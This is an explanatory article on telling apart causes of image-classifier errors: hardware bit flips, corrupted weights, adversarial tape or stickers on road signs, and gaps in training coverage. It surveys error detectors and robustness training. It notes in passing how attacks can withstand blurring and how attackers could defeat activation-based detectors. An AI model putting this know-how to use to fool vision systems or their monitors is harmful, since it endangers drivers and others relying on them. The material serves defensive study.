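If healthy hardware with clean weights gives the same wrong answer, the engineer can try to undo small changes to the input, for example by slightly blurring the picture, shifting it by a pixel or rounding its colours. The engineer can also record the scene again after cleaning the lens or moving the camera slightly. If the answer becomes right, the original input was probably close to a boundary between two answers, as many adversarial examples are.

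Many ordinary mistakes are also close to a boundary, so the engineer needs to check how often the same blur corrects them. If it corrects 60 out of 100, then correcting one more picture is little evidence of an attack. A wrong answer that remains after blurring may still come from an attack, because an attacker who expects blurring can design a change that withstands it. Researchers who design stickers for traffic signs already do something similar when they optimise a sticker over many simulated views. Recording the scene again removes changes someone made to the image file, but it doesn't remove a sticker on the sign.

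### Testing the training data

The engineer can then look up the training examples whose activations are nearest to those of the misread input. If none of them shows the same kind of object or scene, a coverage gap is likely. But an attacked picture often produces activations in the late layers like those of the wrong class, so its nearest examples may all show the wrong kind of object even if the training data contain plenty of the right kind. The engineer should therefore also search the data by label or caption.

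A more direct test is to add examples similar to the one that failed and retrain. Correcting that one answer isn't enough to show that such examples were missing, because retraining changes some answers whatever the new data contain. Ma and colleagues saw answers change when they altered only the order of the examples. The engineer should therefore also train a network with the same number of unrelated examples added, and compare the two on new pictures of the kind that failed. If the similar examples help much more, a coverage gap is the best explanation. If both networks improve, the original may have needed more training of any kind, perhaps because a faulty chip had disrupted its training.

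### One misread road sign

Suppose that a car passes a sign with a limit of 30 km/h and its network reads 80 in 40 successive images. A strip of black tape covers part of the 3. (The figures in this example are invented.)

A single flipped activation is a poor explanation, because it would normally affect only one image. The checksum of the car's weights matches the original, and a laboratory computer also reads 80 from the recorded images. A hardware fault in the car is therefore very unlikely.

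When the engineer edits the tape out of the images, the network reads 30, so the tape caused the error. To find out whether the tape's exact position matters, the engineer adds strips of the same size and colour at random positions to pictures of 100 other signs. The network misreads 35 of them, which suggests that the training data included too few partly covered signs. The training data contain no taped signs. After retraining with 500 taped signs, the network misreads 6 of 100 new ones, compared with 34 after retraining with 500 ordinary signs.

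The table shows the results that each cause would normally produce.

| Cause | Recorded images on another machine with clean weights | Weights in the car | Tape edited out, on the other machine | Random tape on other signs, on the other machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped activation | 30 | Unchanged | 30 | Few errors |
| Corrupted weight | 30 | Changed | 30 | Few errors |
| Tape designed to fool the network | 80 | Unchanged | 30 | Few errors |
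| Coverage gap for taped signs | 80 | Unchanged | 30 | Many errors |
| Hardware damage during training | 80 | Unchanged | 30 or 80 | Few or many errors |

The tests cannot show why the tape was there. Someone may have put it on the sign to mislead cars, since an attacker can exploit a gap in training coverage without designing an adversarial pattern.

An automatic monitor might have given a warning while the car was driving. *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (2018) describes one that raises an alarm when a network's activations form a pattern that did not occur in training. In a test on German traffic signs, the alarm went off for 4.58% of pictures. The network had misread the sign in 54.54% of those cases, so nearly half the alarms were false.

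### Detectors for several kinds of error

Gorbett and Blanchard (2020), in *Utilizing Network Features to Detect Erroneous Inputs*, tried to detect several kinds of error with one tool. They trained a linear classifier on an image network's output probabilities and the activations of its last hidden layer to separate correctly classified pictures from ordinary mistakes, unfamiliar kinds of object, corrupted pictures and attacked pictures. On ImageNet, the classifier scored a random bad input as more suspicious than a random good one about 94% of the time. But a threshold that caught 95% of the bad inputs also flagged 28% of the good ones.

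This detector flags an error without identifying the cause. In a separate test on CIFAR-10, similar classifiers could almost perfectly distinguish two kinds of bad input, such as attacked pictures and pictures of unfamiliar objects. This suggests the activations contain some information about the cause, but these classifiers had trained on examples of both kinds. When Gorbett and Blanchard left the fast gradient sign method out of the training data, the detector's score for pictures attacked that way fell from 0.999 to 0.822, where 0.5 is no better than chance. They did not test hardware faults, and they expect that an attacker who targets the same activations would defeat the detector.

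*Self-Checking Deep Neural Networks for Anomalies and Adversaries in Deployment*, by Xiao, Beschastnikh and colleagues, describes SelfChecker++, a tool that raises an alarm if the activations in most of the layers it checks suggest a different answer from the network's final one. It then generates a picture that is similar to the input but looks more like the training data, and uses it to suggest another answer. SelfChecker++ caught 63.10% of wrong answers and 70.09% of adversarial examples, and raised false alarms on 5.77% of correct answers.

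SelfChecker++ does not identify the cause either, and most of its alarms would be false on an accurate network. If the network is right 99% of the time and the same rates apply, the shares of all answers that set off an alarm are

wrong answers: 0.01 × 63.10% ≈ 0.6%

correct answers: 0.99 × 5.77% ≈ 5.7%

About nine alarms in ten would then be false.

Geissler, Qutub and colleagues (2023), in *A Low-cost Strategic Monitoring Approach for Scalable and Interpretable Error Detection*, built a detector that sorts errors into memory faults and degraded images. It relies on a difference they observed: a harmful bit flip usually makes a few activations extremely large, while noise, blur or poor contrast shifts many activations slightly. With all layers monitored, more than 95% of its alarms were correct about both the error and its category, but about two thirds of the test data were faulty, far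 more than in normal use. Geissler and colleagues did not test the detector on adversarial examples or unfamiliar objects, which might also shift many activations slightly.

A newer detector, described in *ESupNNet* (Cano-Páez, Entrena and Lindoso, 2026), covers only corrupted weights. It is a small second network that checks whether a classifier's scores are consistent with each other. In one example, a flipped bit made a classifier misread a handwritten 5 as a 7. For a real 7, the score for 6 is normally the lowest, but here it was among the highest. Across five image classifiers, the second network was right in about 90% to 96% of cases, with false alarms on 2.6% to 12% of correct answers.

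Cano-Páez and colleagues trained the detector only on pictures that the undamaged classifier gets right. An unfamiliar object might also produce an odd combination of scores, so an alarm alone does not prove that a weight is corrupted. They recommend reloading the weights and running the picture again, which is a much better test. If the answer changes, a corrupted weight is the likely cause.

Even at a false alarm rate of 2.6%, a car that processes 30 images per second would get about 2,800 false alarms an hour. It could hardly reload its weights every time. It could check the weights' checksums before reloading, or wait for repeated alarms, since a corrupted weight stays wrong from one image to the next.

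### How adversarial training affects fault tolerance

A repair for one type of failure can make a network more vulnerable to another. In *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models*, Dangarikar and Merkel (2026) trained small networks on the MNIST handwritten digits and then set a growing share of their weights to zero. These faults imitate permanently stuck memory cells rather than soft errors, so reloading the weights would not repair them.

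The table gives the average accuracy and standard deviation over five runs with adversarial training. The attack was projected gradient descent.

| Weights set to zero | Unaltered digits | Attacked digits |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98.35% ± 0.16 | 91.17% ± 0.92 |
| 40% | 70.41% ± 31.10 | 60.47% ± 29.54 |
| 80% | 11.80% ± 0.39 | 11.33% ± 0.22 |

As more weights were set to zero, networks without adversarial training kept their accuracy on unaltered digits for longer. Dangarikar and Merkel report this only in a graph, where the two curves separate noticeably after 20% of the weights are zero. They suggest that adversarial training moves the boundary between answers away from the training examples and that damaged weights move it back, but they did not test this explanation.

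The results at 40% vary so much that the average of 70.41% has a standard error of about 14 points. The outcome evidently depends heavily on which weights fail. The adversarially trained networks also had five extra rounds of training, which may have contributed to the difference. But Dangarikar and Merkel cite an earlier study by Tsai and colleagues, which also found that adversarial training made networks more sensitive to changes in their weights.

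The result may not apply to soft errors, because setting a weight to zero is a mild change compared with turning it into 10³⁸, and cosmic rays would not damage 40% of a network's weights at once. A developer who uses adversarial training should still repeat any fault-injection tests afterwards.

### Training against corrupted weights

Training against random bit flips can also protect a network from an attacker's flips. In *Random and Adversarial Bit Error Robustness*, Stutz, Chandramoorthy and colleagues (2021) wanted networks to tolerate the random errors that appear when a chip runs at low voltage to save energy. They restricted every weight to a narrow range and flipped random bits during training. To their surprise, this also gave strong protection against an attacker's flips. Training against an attacker's flips worked better still. A network trained this way had an error rate of 26.22%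 on CIFAR-10 with up to 320 such flips, compared with more than 90% for an unprotected network.

Training with random changes seems to help less against altered pictures, since noise hardly helped Sutton and colleagues on CIFAR-10. The difference may arise because the narrow range of the weights limits the damage from any flip, random or chosen. Rakin and colleagues had got no benefit from training with harmful flips, but Stutz and colleagues did, perhaps because they used a faster and more effective method to find them.

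Pranto, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Hessian-aware Training for Enhancing DNNs Resilience to Parameter Corruptions*, tried to make the loss less sensitive to changes in the weights. If one pictures the loss as a landscape over all possible weights, they wanted training to end on flat ground and not in a steep valley. Their training program estimates how sharply the loss curves and adds a penalty:

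training loss = ordinary loss + α × (estimated curvature)

The constant α controls the strength of the penalty. With this training, an attacker needed 31 flips instead of 13 to reduce ResNet-18 to guessing on ImageNet, and 29 instead of 11 for ResNet-50. But in 37% of the tested ResNet-50 weights, down from 43%, a single flip still cut accuracy by more than a tenth. The training therefore helps only a little against a single random flip, and an attacker who can flip a top exponent bit still has millions of weights to choose from.

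Developers already used other methods to flatten this landscape, mainly to improve accuracy on new inputs. When Pranto and colleagues tried these methods on a small network, the share of vulnerable weights changed by little more than one percentage point. Training that improves accuracy on new inputs does not necessarily protect a network from flipped bits.

A repair for rounding differences in language models might also help against small hardware errors. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty trained models to widen the gap between the most likely token and the next one. On school mathematics problems, this made 35% fewer tokens change with the batch, but it lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 2.9 percentage points. A wider gap should also protect against a small error in an activation, but not an enormous one.

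### Adversarial training and rare groups

Standard robustness scores cannot show whether adversarial training helps or harms groups that are rare in the training data. RobustBench reports averages over all test pictures. The classes in CIFAR-10 are equally common, and the digits in the MNIST experiment are nearly so. If a group makes up 1% of the test pictures and its accuracy falls by 30 points, the average falls by only 0.3 points. That is easy to miss when adversarially trained networks lose an average of 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 compared with similar ordinary networks.

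There are reasons to expect harm. In an artificial problem studied by Schmidt and colleagues, one example could be enough for ordinary accuracy but not for resistance to attack. A network may therefore learn to recognise a rare object from a few pictures and still be easy to fool about it. Elimadi proposes that adversarial training makes networks discard fragile features, and some rare objects may differ from common ones only in a faint detail.

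Adversarial training could also help, because it alters each picture anew every time the network trains on it, which makes a handful of rare examples harder to memorise. But changes of at most 8/255 cannot turn a daytime scene into a night scene, so they would not close that gap in coverage. To find out the effect on a particular network, a developer would have to measure clean and robust accuracy for each group, with and without adversarial training.

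### Updating the protections after retraining

Adding data to close a coverage gap can interfere with protections against hardware faults. New kinds of pictures may produce larger activations than the old training data did, even without a fault, and range restriction would cut them off if it kept the old limits. The developer therefore has to measure the limits again after retraining.

The developer also has to update the stored checksums to match the new weights and retrain any detector such as ESupNNet on the repaired network's normal pattern of scores. If the developer forgets either step, the repaired network may set off alarms that seem to indicate a hardware fault.
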